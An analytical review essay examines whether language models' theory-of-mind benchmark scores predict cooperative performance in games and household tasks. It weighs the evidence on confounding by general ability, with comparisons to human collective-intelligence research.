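This suggests that a model can be a better crewmate without being a worse impostor. It doesn't directly contradict Mirakhor's result, because Ahn and colleagues compared win rates, and their crews seem to have won mostly by completing tasks. To test the trade-off, researchers would have to compare models' detection scores with their impostor results against the same opponents.

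### 90,720 games and nine models

The Impostor Game has no map or tasks. In Fu's *Who's the Impostor?*, three players get the same word and the fourth gets a related one. The players describe their words and vote on who has the different one. Nine models played 90,720 games in five modes, and their win rates as the impostor ranged from 27.8 to 69 percent.

Models that detected the impostor more accurately tended to have better results, with a correlation of about 0.61 and a p-value of 0.17. A standard Pearson test on nine models would give a p-value of about 0.08 for that correlation, while seven models would give 0.15 and six 0.20. Fu may have left some models out or used a different test, but the abstract includes neither detail. Even with all nine models, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.09 to 0.91, so the study doesn't establish a link in either direction.

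The number of games does help in estimating the effect of speaking order. Fu randomised the order in each game, so the games can serve as the sample. Speaking in the middle or late in the round lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.64.

The evidence favours a link between detection and winning for the majority in games where the team wins by finding the opponent. It gives little reason to expect the same link in games decided by tasks, and the evidence on deception is too uncertain to show whether deception helps the minority. A stronger test of the majority's ToM would measure players' beliefs before the discussion in one set of games, then test in another set whether better detectors help teammates from other models win.

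## Reporting a partner's beliefs and acting on them

A link between theory of mind (ToM) and teamwork makes most sense if models that can identify what a partner thinks also act on it. Riemer and colleagues found that language models often fail to do this. They therefore argue that high literal ToM (stating or predicting what others believe or do) is a poor guide to functional ToM (choosing actions that suit the partner).

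### An opponent that always plays the same move

Riemer and colleagues had each model play at least 30 games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move in all 100 rounds of a game. They used separate prompts for acting and predicting, both of which included the rules and a log of the earlier rounds. In the acting prompt, they then asked the model which option it chose, while in the predicting prompt they had it complete the next line of the log with the opponent's move.

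Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8 percent of its opponent's moves correctly but lost 0.971 points per round. Its wrong predictions would account for only 0.048 of those points, and the rest of the loss came from not acting on its predictions. To see where the 0.048 comes from, suppose the opponent always plays rock. A player who wrongly expects scissors plays rock and ties, which is one point worse than winning, while a player who wrongly expects paper plays scissors and loses, which is two points worse. If both mistakes are equally common, a wrong prediction loses 1.5 points on average, and 3.2 percent of 1.5 is 0.048.

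The models chose the three moves about equally often. This is the safest strategy against an unknown expert, but it doesn't exploit an opponent's habits.

Every line of the log showed the opponent making the same move, so a model trained to continue text only had to repeat that move to predict the next one. The score of 96.8 percent could therefore reflect pattern completion. If so, the model had no understanding of its opponent to act on.

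Accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, predicted 96.7 percent of moves correctly when it completed the log, 59.6 percent when the prompt posed an ordinary question, and 33.5 percent, the same as guessing, when it also had to reason step by step. A literal score therefore applies only to the prompt used, and a different prompt could change how models rank.

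### Better predictors that played worse

Riemer and colleagues tested eight language models in this experiment, all from 2023. Random play would lose 1 point per round.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly (%) | Points lost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 95.6 | 0.972 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 94.3 | 0.904 |
| Llama-2 13B | 96.7 | 1.015 |
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 93.7 | 0.891 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.971 |
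| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.542 |

Across the six Llama-2 models, accuracy and points lost correlate at +0.95, so the better predictors played worse. The correlation is statistically significant (95 percent interval 0.63 to above 0.99). Adding Falcon hardly changes it, but adding Mixtral as well brings it to zero.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text-completion model into a chat assistant, explains much of the pattern. The three Chat models predicted less accurately than the three base models (93.4 against 96.4 percent on average) but lost fewer points (0.88 against 0.99). This difference between the groups accounts for 87 percent of the numerator of $r$. Riemer and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning shifts a model from plain text completion, which helps with prediction, towards making decisions.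 If so, instruction tuning would lower prediction accuracy and improve play, without better prediction causing worse play.

All six models also played close to randomly. The margins of error for the Chat models' losses, 0.14 to 0.17 points, are larger than the 0.10-point difference between the groups. So the correlation of 0.95 came from six closely related models whose playing strength barely differed, and adding one unrelated model eliminated it. A correlation in the direction researchers hope for could disappear in the same way.

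### Newer models

Riemer and colleagues also tested a more recent reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Against the opponent that never changed its move, it lost 0.074 points per round, slightly less than a simple learning program designed for such games. But it predicted 63.7 percent of the moves correctly, and following its predictions would have lost 0.544 points per round. A player can do well against this opponent without predicting its moves, by noticing that paper keeps winning.

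The same model's predictions were correct 38.6 percent of the time against an opponent that reacted to its moves, and it lost 0.906 points per round. Its success against the fixed opponent therefore didn't carry over to one that required more adaptation.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a harder version of the task, with 15 opponents and 300 rounds per game. Each opponent followed a pattern, such as playing whatever would have beaten the other player's previous move. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 beat the simpler, non-adaptive opponents more often than people did, and found the patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on. So failing to exploit an obvious habit was largely a weakness of older and smaller models.

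Wang and colleagues then searched automatically for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B tracked only how often the opponent made each move, while those for the stronger language models also tracked which moves followed which. This suggests that players with richer models of their opponent tend to play better, but Wang and colleagues inferred those opponent models from the same moves that decided the games. They didn't ask the language models for predictions separately, so we can't tell from this study whether literal scores would have identified the better players.

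### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) measured both kinds of ToM in a cooperative setting. The benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D home, most of them for three agents. Agents must move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent has private information, can send only a limited number of messages, and cannot enter some rooms. In just over half of the tasks, agents can message only certain partners.

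In one task, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. The first agent knows which cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. The second knows where the frame is but not where it should go. The third knows neither. To succeed, the first agent has to realise that the others don't know which cabinet to use and tell them before they act.

A program computes the functional score by checking whether the objects and furniture are in the right state at the end. The agents then answer questions about what the others know, such as what a partner would say if asked whether a cabinet is open, and these answers determine the literal score.

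An agent might fail such a task because it can't find a cupboard, which has nothing to do with ToM. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues first ran every task with all private information revealed to every agent and kept only the tasks that the agents completed. Without this check, 51 percent of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. In the main test, agents got twice as many turns and messages as in the check.

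The check makes it likely that missing information was the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that every model tested later could handle the physical part of the task. A model that navigates worse than the one used for the check could still fail because of its navigation.

A coding agent wrote the tasks, using earlier ones as examples. Current models had failed 80 percent of the examples used for the standard tasks and 90 percent of those used for the hard tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which each model succeeded. The margins of error imply that each figure comes from 40 tasks, each run three times.

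| Model | Standard: task completed (%) | Standard: beliefs correct (%) | Hard: task completed (%) | Hard: beliefs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

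*Some runs are missing and count as failures on both measures.

No model completed any of the hard tasks in all three runs, while the belief scores on those tasks averaged 45 percent. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. *ToMAS* (2026), a later benchmark built from failures of multi-agent systems, cites the score of zero on the hard tasks as evidence that the two abilities are separate.

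The zero adds little information to the averages, though. If a model completes 6.7 percent of its runs and all tasks are equally difficult, it has a 0.03 percent chance of completing a given task three times in a row. Over 40 tasks, the expected number of such successes is about 0.01. The difference between 5 and 45 percent on single runs is more informative.

### What went wrong in 40 failed runs

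Juneja and colleagues read through 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor coordination of who knew what. They describe five patterns:

- **Withheld information (7 runs).** In the picture-frame task, the second agent guessed a cabinet and told the third to use it. The first agent worked on other jobs and named the right cabinet only after the frame was on the wrong one.
- **Facts that never reached a partner (8 runs).** An agent opened a fridge but never told the agent that needed to know it was open.
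- **Wasted messages (4 runs).** An agent that knew the right table could message only one partner. It twice tried to reach someone else, and sent that partner a less important fact.
- **Ignored limits.** An agent twice asked a partner to put a bowl in a room the partner couldn't enter.
- **Private goals.** Half of the tasks also give agents goals of their own. In one, an agent announced that it would close a fridge the team needed open, and then did so.

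The first and third patterns are convincing examples of poor functional ToM. The second is less convincing, because the functional score depends only on the state of the house. If the fridge is open, that part of the task counts as complete even if nobody knows, so the missing message can't by itself explain the failure. The last pattern may reflect a choice between conflicting instructions, since the agent's private goal was to have the fridge closed.

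The audit also doesn't show that the agents had the right beliefs when they acted. The first agent in the picture-frame task may have understood that its partners didn't know the cabinet and still failed to tell them, or it may never have considered what they knew. Only the first would be a failure to use a belief. The agents' answers to the belief questions don't show which happened, because the agents gave them after the run, when they had seen all the messages and the results of their actions.

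### A gap in level is not a lack of correlation

Even if models act poorly on their beliefs about a partner, those with more accurate beliefs could still be better teammates. Suppose three models answer 40, 60 and 80 percent of belief questions correctly and complete 4, 6 and 8 percent of their tasks. The two scores are far apart, but their correlation is exactly 1. If the models instead answer 50, 60 and 70 percent correctly and complete 70, 50 and 60 percent of their tasks, both scores average 60 percent, but the correlation is −0.5.

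A gap between belief accuracy and task success is also hard to interpret because a belief question needs one correct answer, while a household task may need several agents to make many good decisions in a row. If a task requires five decisions and agents get each right 60 percent of the time, they complete only about 8 percent of the tasks. Agents could therefore show a large gap even if they used every correct belief perfectly.

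*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a large gap alongside a positive correlation. The researchers gave 14 models excerpts from counselling, emotional-support and persuasion conversations and asked what the speakers believed, wanted or felt. Most models answered more than 80 percent correctly. The models then received only a description of a speaker's mental state and had to choose which of four options continued the conversation. Most scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because the wrong options closely resembled the right one.

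The rank correlation between the two tasks was nevertheless 0.67. Models that were better at inferring mental states tended to be better at forecasting from them, although nearly all the models forecast badly. The Pearson correlation wasn't statistically significant, partly because it measures how well a straight line fits the scores, and Gemini 3 Pro scored far above every other model on the forecasts, at about 83 percent.

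This result is weak evidence about how the same models would cooperate, because choosing the next lines of a conversation isn't teamwork. But it shows why even a very low functional score isn't enough to determine whether literal scores predict success.

### EnactToM's own correlations

Juneja and colleagues don't report how closely the two scores correlate across models, but readers can calculate it from the table above.

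| Tasks | Models | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All seven | 0.63 | −0.24 to 0.94 |
| Standard | Four with complete runs | 0.00 | −0.96 to 0.96 |
| Hard | All seven | 0.25 | −0.62 to 0.84 |
| Hard | Four with complete runs | 0.95 | −0.17 to 1.00 |

Excluding the three models with missing runs eliminates the correlation on standard tasks and makes it nearly perfect on hard ones. None of the four values is statistically significant, and each has its own problems.

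#### Missing runs

A missing run counts as a failure on both measures, lowering both scores. Suppose two models would each complete 30 percent of tasks and answer 30 percent of belief questions correctly. If half of the second model's runs are missing, it scores 15 percent on both measures. The first model would then appear to have better beliefs and be the better teammate, even though the models differ only in how many runs are missing.

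This probably explains much of the 0.63 on standard tasks. DeepSeek v3.2 has a belief score of zero on the standard tasks and 36.7 percent on the hard ones, while Kimi K2.5 has 5 percent on the standard tasks and 44.2 percent on the hard ones. It's unlikely that both models understood their partners so much better on harder tasks. Counting only the runs that took place would be better than dropping the models, provided the missing runs weren't mostly difficult ones.

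Without those models only four remain, and o3 strongly influences the result. It had the highest belief score on standard tasks but completed fewer of them than the other three. The interval from −0.96 to 0.96 includes almost every possible correlation, so a correlation of 0.00 is no evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

#### The floor on hard tasks

On hard tasks, each of the seven models succeeds in only 4 to 10 of 120 runs. If they all had the same true success rate, their counts would vary by chance about as much as they actually do. The functional score therefore can't distinguish the models (a floor effect), and any correlation with it would mostly reflect chance.

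The jump in the correlation from 0.25 to 0.95 shows how much it depends on a few runs. Leaving out DeepSeek alone raises it to 0.81. DeepSeek had a fairly low belief score and the most successes, but only two more successes than Gemini Pro.

#### Tasks that models had already failed

The hard tasks were also selected because models failed them. Their generator started mostly from tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek v3.2 had failed. Juneja and colleagues also describe accepting a new task only if a target model failed it with private information and succeeded with full information. This is a sensible way to build a difficult benchmark, but it lowers the functional scores without necessarily lowering the belief scores, so part of the gap between them comes from how the tasks were selected.

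On the standard tasks there is no such gap between belief scores and task completion. On average, the seven models completed 18.7 percent of their runs and scored 19.1 percent on the belief questions. Among the four models with complete runs, the belief score rose from 27 percent on standard tasks to 51 percent on hard ones, while task completion fell from 28 to 5 percent. It isn't clear why belief questions should be easier on harder tasks, but the two sets of questions are evidently not comparable. The claim that models know what their partners know but fail to act on it rests entirely on the hard tasks.

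Choosing tasks because GPT-5.4 failed them may also distort the ranking of the models, since those tasks are likely to be harder for GPT-5.4 than for a model with different weaknesses. A better set for measuring a correlation would cover a wide range of difficulty and be chosen without regard to how any tested model performed.

### Do literal tests mislead?

Riemer and colleagues argue against literal tests without relying on a correlation. We assume that a person who can predict what someone will do will use that prediction in their own decisions, so psychologists can learn a lot by asking questions. A language model may answer a question one way and act as if it believed something else, so a good answer doesn't justify assuming that the model will act on it. Riemer and colleagues call existing ToM benchmarks "broken" because developers who relied on them could give a model more freedom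 to act than it can handle.

They accept that literal ToM is enough when a system only informs people who make the decisions themselves. They add that accuracy can be misleading even for a model that always acts on its predictions, because some errors matter more than others. In Hanabi, for example, a wrong prediction about whether a partner will play a dangerous card can lose the team a life, while one about discarding a useless card does no harm.

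Their argument is sound as a warning that an individual model's ability to cooperate should be tested in cooperative tasks. But it doesn't show that literal ToM is irrelevant to success. If a task can't be done without knowing what a partner knows, a model needs accurate beliefs about that partner to succeed, even though having them doesn't guarantee success.

The benefit of better beliefs about a partner depends on why models fail to use them. Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations. The model may lack ToM and answer correctly for another reason, such as familiarity with the test. It may have the ability but use it only when a situation looks like a ToM problem. Or it may represent the partner's beliefs but not use them to choose its actions. In the last case, better beliefs would help little until training or a different prompt connected them to the model's decisions.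 That connection seems to have been weak in the older models, because a large gap remained in Riemer and colleagues' games even when the prompt included the opponent's next move.

There is some evidence that a newer model's beliefs do affect its actions. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. The model played 50 games against each of five fixed strategies. After every sentence of its reasoning, it had to say which strategy it was facing and what it would do.

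The model's belief about the opponent usually settled before its choice of action, and changes in the belief helped predict later changes in the action more than changes in the action helped predict later changes in the belief. The table gives the results at the end of the reasoning.

| Opponent's strategy | Correctly identified (%) | Probability of the best move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88 | 83 |
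| Always defects | 96 | 94 |
| Chooses at random | 26 | 87 |
| Cooperates until the model first defects, then always defects | 21 | 88 |
| Copies the model's last move | 51 | 35 |

The model rarely identified the random opponent but played well against it, because defecting is the best reply and the model tended to defect when it was unsure. Cooperating is the best reply to the opponent that copied the model's last move, and the model generally cooperated when it recognised that strategy. When it mistook this opponent for one that always defects, it defected. So a correct belief matters most in games where it changes the best move, and the correlation would be weaker in a study that includes many games where it doesn't.

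The model also often lost a correct belief before it acted. In 94.6 percent of the rounds in which it misidentified the copying opponent, it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Testing the model at that earlier point would have shown good literal ToM followed by a bad move, as if the model had failed to act on a belief it still held.

This evidence comes from one small model playing against simple programs, and the order of belief and action within its reasoning doesn't prove that one caused the other. But the method would improve a benchmark like EnactToM. If agents answered belief questions just before each important decision, researchers could separate runs where an agent misunderstood its partner from runs where it understood and still chose badly. They could then check whether models that misunderstand less often also complete more tasks.

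## What else could produce the correlation

If models that understand their partners better act on that understanding, their teams should do better, which would produce a positive correlation like the 0.76 in *LLM-Hanabi*. But the same correlation can arise in at least three other ways. In the table, each arrow points from a cause to its effect.

| Account | Arrow diagram | What we would expect if it is the main cause |
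|---|---|---|
| ToM helps teams | ToM score ← ToM → team success | Improving a model's ToM and nothing else improves its team's results, especially when partners know different things |
| General ability raises both | ToM score ← general ability → team success | Tests that involve no other minds correlate with team success just as highly, and the correlation disappears among equally able models |
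| Success raises the ToM score | Team success → ToM score | The same model gets a higher ToM score when its games go better, and the correlation disappears when ToM scores come from a separate test |
| Shared method | ToM score ← same prompt or judge → team score | The correlation shrinks when researchers change the prompt or judge for only one of the scores |

These accounts can all be partly true. Success can't raise a ToM score that comes from a separate written test, and Iseno and colleagues still found mostly positive correlations with such tests. But success could raise the ToM score in Hanabi, where both scores come from the same games. Researchers could check this by having a weak model take over positions that a strong team had reached. If Llama 3.1 8B understood hints much better in R1's positions than in its own, R1's good play would explain part of R1's high ToM score.

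The shared prompt is a more likely source of the correlation than a biased judge, which scored only the ToM statements and so couldn't directly raise both Hanabi scores. Models explained their hints and chose their moves in the same reply, so a model that loses track of a long prompt may do both badly. Asking for the explanations in a separate, shorter prompt would show how much this matters.

General ability is the hardest alternative to rule out because it can affect both theory-of-mind and collaboration scores, however researchers collect them. In the dialogue games, scores on questions that don't involve minds correlated with game scores about as strongly as scores on first-order questions did, which is some reason to suspect that general ability contributes to the correlation.

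### How strong a common cause would have to be

A partial correlation measures how closely two scores are related among models of the same general ability. To calculate it, we fit a line that predicts ToM scores from general ability and note how far each model lies above or below the line. We then do the same for team scores and correlate the two sets of differences. With $x$ for the ToM score, $y$ for the team score and $g$ for general ability, this is equivalent to

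$$r_{xy\cdot g}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{xg}\,r_{yg}$ is the correlation that general ability would produce by itself. The table shows how much of the 0.76 correlation remains if general ability correlates equally with both scores.

| Correlation of general ability with each score | Correlation it would produce by itself | Partial correlation left |
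|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.26 |

So a common factor that correlates at about 0.87 with each score could produce the whole Hanabi correlation. If it correlated at 0.80 with each score instead, the partial correlation would be (0.76 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.33. Whether any correlation remains for ToM to explain therefore depends on a fairly small difference in how closely the scores follow general ability.

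Reasoning training might have raised both game and ToM scores, but it explains almost none of the correlation between them in the published Hanabi results. The five reasoning models averaged 25.2 points in the game and 82.6 in first-order ToM, while the other nine models averaged 11.7 and 77.1. Controlling for whether a model is a reasoning model lowers the correlation only from 0.76 to 0.75. General ability could still explain the correlation, because it also varies widely among models of the same type. GPT-4.1, for example, isn't a reasoning model, but its team had the second-best game score.

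### The common factor in benchmark scores

Nobody has published the correlations with general ability that would show whether it explains the correlation in Hanabi, but there is good evidence on how closely ordinary benchmarks follow a common factor. Most of this evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If this combination, called the first principal component, accounts for most of the variance, a single number can largely replace the separate scores.

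*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on benchmarks of general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first principal component of the scores accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three for about 97 percent. Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

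Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, using scores on non-agent benchmarks and results only from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming skill was especially informative. The agents worked alone, so this doesn't show that the same benchmarks predict teamwork, but the result makes it more plausible that general ability strongly affects performance in games.

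*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the same technique to test whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. The researchers calculated a capabilities score for each model from twelve ordinary benchmarks, then correlated these scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capabilities score.

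Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would measure something distinct from general ability, so they recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with general ability. It would be useful for ToM benchmarks to report this too, because a test about beliefs may still mostly measure how capable a model is.

Two newer papers found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related technique, to a much larger set of models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) repeated the test on frontier models and found only one factor larger than random data would produce.

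| Study | Models | Variance due to the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models | 79.4% |

These percentages can be converted to correlations and compared with the 0.87 that a common factor would need. The share of variance that a factor explains is the average squared correlation between a benchmark and the factor, so a share of 75 percent means a typical correlation of $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87. Two benchmarks that each correlate with the factor at 0.87, and have nothing else in common, would correlate with each other at about 0.75.

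Direct comparisons between benchmarks give similar figures. The average correlation among the twelve benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used was 0.68 for chat models. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The correlation of 0.76 in Hanabi is therefore about what we would expect between two benchmarks even if neither involved ToM.

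A large first principal component doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Principal component analysis summarises any set of scores, whatever caused them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with latent factor models, which make assumptions about hidden causes that researchers can test against the data. Many separate skills could instead improve together because developers use more computing power and better data. That would confound the correlation just as much, since better-trained models would still tend to score higher on both ToM and teamwork.

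*Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. The fourteen Hanabi models also range from weak to strong, so the comparison seems fair for them. It would be less useful for a study of closely matched models.

ToM could also be partly separate from general ability. Between a fifth and a third of the variance usually lies outside the first component, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second dimension in 39 benchmarks that are otherwise well approximated by one. It is still unknown whether ToM scores vary independently of general ability and, if they do, whether the independent part predicts teamwork.

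### Adjusting for general ability with fourteen models

Controlling for each Hanabi model's general benchmark score would be an obvious next step, but with fourteen models the partial correlation would be very uncertain. With one variable held constant, the standard error on Fisher's scale is $1/\sqrt{n-4}$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, so a partial correlation of 0.33 would have a 95 percent interval of −0.27 to 0.75. Detecting a true partial correlation of that size with 80 percent power would take about 70 independent models, and these fourteen aren't fully independent.

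The result would also depend heavily on which benchmark the researchers chose. If one benchmark correlated at 0.80 with both scores and another at 0.87, ToM would appear to have a separate link with teamwork using the first benchmark but not the second. Fourteen models are too few to distinguish these cases, because an observed correlation of 0.80 has an interval of 0.47 to 0.93, so researchers should choose the benchmark before they see the results.

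Noise in the benchmark would also make the adjustment for general ability incomplete. Suppose general ability produces the entire 0.76, but the benchmark measures it with a reliability of 0.80. The benchmark's correlation with each score would then be about 0.78, instead of the 0.87 expected without noise. Adjusting for the benchmark would leave a partial correlation of 0.39, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of ToM.

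Adjusting for general ability can also remove a real effect. For example, general ability might be the average of four skills, including ToM, that help a team equally. Improving a model's ToM would then improve its team's result. But if two models have the same average and one has better ToM, its other skills must be worse by the same total amount, so their teams should do equally well, and the partial correlation would be zero even though ToM helps.

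This is a serious possibility because the line between ToM and general ability isn't clear. A broad benchmark may include questions about people's intentions, and belief questions require memory and reading comprehension. A mathematics or programming benchmark would be less likely to test ToM, but it might miss other abilities that help with both belief questions and games. It's probably best to report several adjustments and explain what each one holds constant. If the partial correlation changes a lot from one adjustment to the next, the data can't separate ToM from general ability.

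### The same dispute about human groups

Psychologists have much larger samples but still disagree about this. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, had 192 groups of two to five people do tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 to 44 percent of the variance.

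Collective intelligence correlated at 0.26 with the members' average score on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people identify mental states from photographs of eyes. It correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the most intelligent member's score. The difference between 0.26 and 0.15 is small, although the result is often cited as evidence that social perceptiveness matters more than intelligence. Even if all 192 groups had both scores, the difference would be significant by Williams's test only if average Eyes score and average intelligence correlated with each other at about 0.7 or more.

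Bates and Gupta (2017) objected that individual intelligence explains most of the result. In their studies of 26, 40 and 40 groups, it "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences" (quoted in Rowe, Hattie and Munro, *High-performing teams*, 2024). They found no significant link between social perceptiveness and group performance.

Woolley's side replied with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How the group worked together was the strongest predictor of collective intelligence, followed by individual skill and then group composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the collaboration process was about twice as important as individual skill, which still leaves individual skill a substantial role.

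Rowe and colleagues criticise this analysis for including only the team's own studies and leaving out published work that mostly disagrees. An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), found that every independent attempt to replicate the general factor had failed at least partly, while every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors had succeeded. However, about 80 percent of the studies were too small to reliably detect the correlations they tested for. The 2024 study found no link with social perceptiveness, but it had only 29 groups, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.26 only about a quarter of the time.

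Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, made the adjustment closest to the one that would be useful for language models. They tested 105 pairs of students on problems with one right answer and used a different emotion-recognition test. The standardised coefficient for social sensitivity was 0.39 before they adjusted for cognitive ability, confidence and personality, and 0.22 afterwards. It remained significant, although they had predicted that it wouldn't.

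Average individual intelligence correlated with the pairs' performance at 0.65, much more than in the 2010 study. Part of that increase may be because Blanchard and colleagues split one reasoning test, using half the items to measure individual intelligence and the other half as one of the three tasks for pairs. Their tasks also depended more on reasoning than those in the 2010 study, so each result could be right for its own kind of task.

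The Eyes test overlaps with general ability. *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences* (Peterson and Miller, 2012) found that verbal IQ helped explain the Eyes test scores of 42 students, while performance on a face perception test did not. That could help explain why Engel and colleagues found that Eyes test scores predicted performance even in online groups. The overlap also means that adjusting for IQ could remove some real differences in ToM, just as adjusting for a broad benchmark could in language models.

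### Measuring people alone and with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann partly address this problem in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) by comparing how people performed alone and with an AI. If ToM scores only reflect general ability, they should predict performance in both conditions. If ToM helps people collaborate, the scores should predict performance more strongly when people work with the AI.

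The data come from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered three questions alone, then nine with access to either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, assigned at random. People working alone got 55.5 percent right. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised performance by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

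They estimated two abilities for each person. If $\theta_i$ is person $i$'s ability alone, $\kappa_i$ their ability with an AI, $\beta_j$ the difficulty of question $j$ and $\gamma_j$ the change in its difficulty when an AI is available, then

$$\Pr(\text{correct alone})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

$$\Pr(\text{correct with AI})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa_i-\beta_j-\gamma_j)}}$$

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. People's ability when working alone correlated at 0.34 with their ability when working with an AI. The correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to estimate. People who did well alone tended to do well with an AI, but the ranking changed considerably.

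Language models then scored each person's prompts for signs of ToM, such as taking into account what information the AI had. The link between ToM and correct answers was stronger when people worked with an AI than when they worked alone, by 0.65 on the log-odds scale (95 percent interval 0.02 to 1.26). The estimate for solo work was 0.40 (−0.16 to 0.99).

The difference barely supports a specific link between ToM and joint work, since the lower limit of its interval is close to zero. ToM may still be related to working alone, because the interval for the solo result includes a fairly strong link. With a narrower definition of ToM, the difference was larger, at 1.53 (0.48 to 2.57). The ToM score had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability that solo ability couldn't predict, so most of what makes someone good at working with an AI is something other than ToM.

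ToM also predicted the quality of the AI's replies, while solo ability did not. Riedl and Weidmann calculated each person's usual ToM score from their prompts on the other questions, to avoid scoring the same text twice. The link became stronger when they controlled for effort and simple measures of writing quality. People also tended to get better replies on questions where their prompts showed more ToM than they usually did. General ability can't easily explain differences between one person's prompts, but a clear prompt might get a better reply even if its author never considered what the AI knew.

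A more general weakness is that all the ToM scores came from the part of the study where people worked with an AI. Someone who was good at writing prompts, or was more interested in the chatbot than in the solo questions, could have scored high on ToM and done especially well in that part. Leaving out the prompt for the question being analysed doesn't remove this effect. A separate ToM test before the session would be a better check. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that the study is observational and that traits linked to both prompting skill and ToM could explain the results.

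The design would still be useful for language models. In Hanabi, researchers could have each model play some games in which players can see their own cards and others under the usual rules. Both versions require planning and knowledge of the rules, but only the usual version requires players to infer their cards from hints. If ToM helps teams, models with higher ToM scores should lose fewer points when their cards are hidden. If general ability explains the correlation, ToM scores should predict results about equally well in both versions.

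This comparison would come closer to isolating the effect of inference about partners than adjusting for a general benchmark would. It would still be imperfect, because hidden cards also make the game harder in ways unrelated to partners, such as requiring players to remember old hints. Measuring a modest difference precisely would also require far more than fourteen models.

### Which claims survive without an intervention

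Even if general ability raises both scores, a ToM score can still help forecast teamwork. Developers could use it to screen models before running team tests, if the ToM test costs less to run. A score from full games of Hanabi would save no money, because those games already measure how well the team plays.

Ordinary benchmarks already predict performance in agent tasks fairly well, so there is little reason to run a theory-of-mind test unless it improves predictions for new models. Developers should also check that the predictions hold with different prompts.

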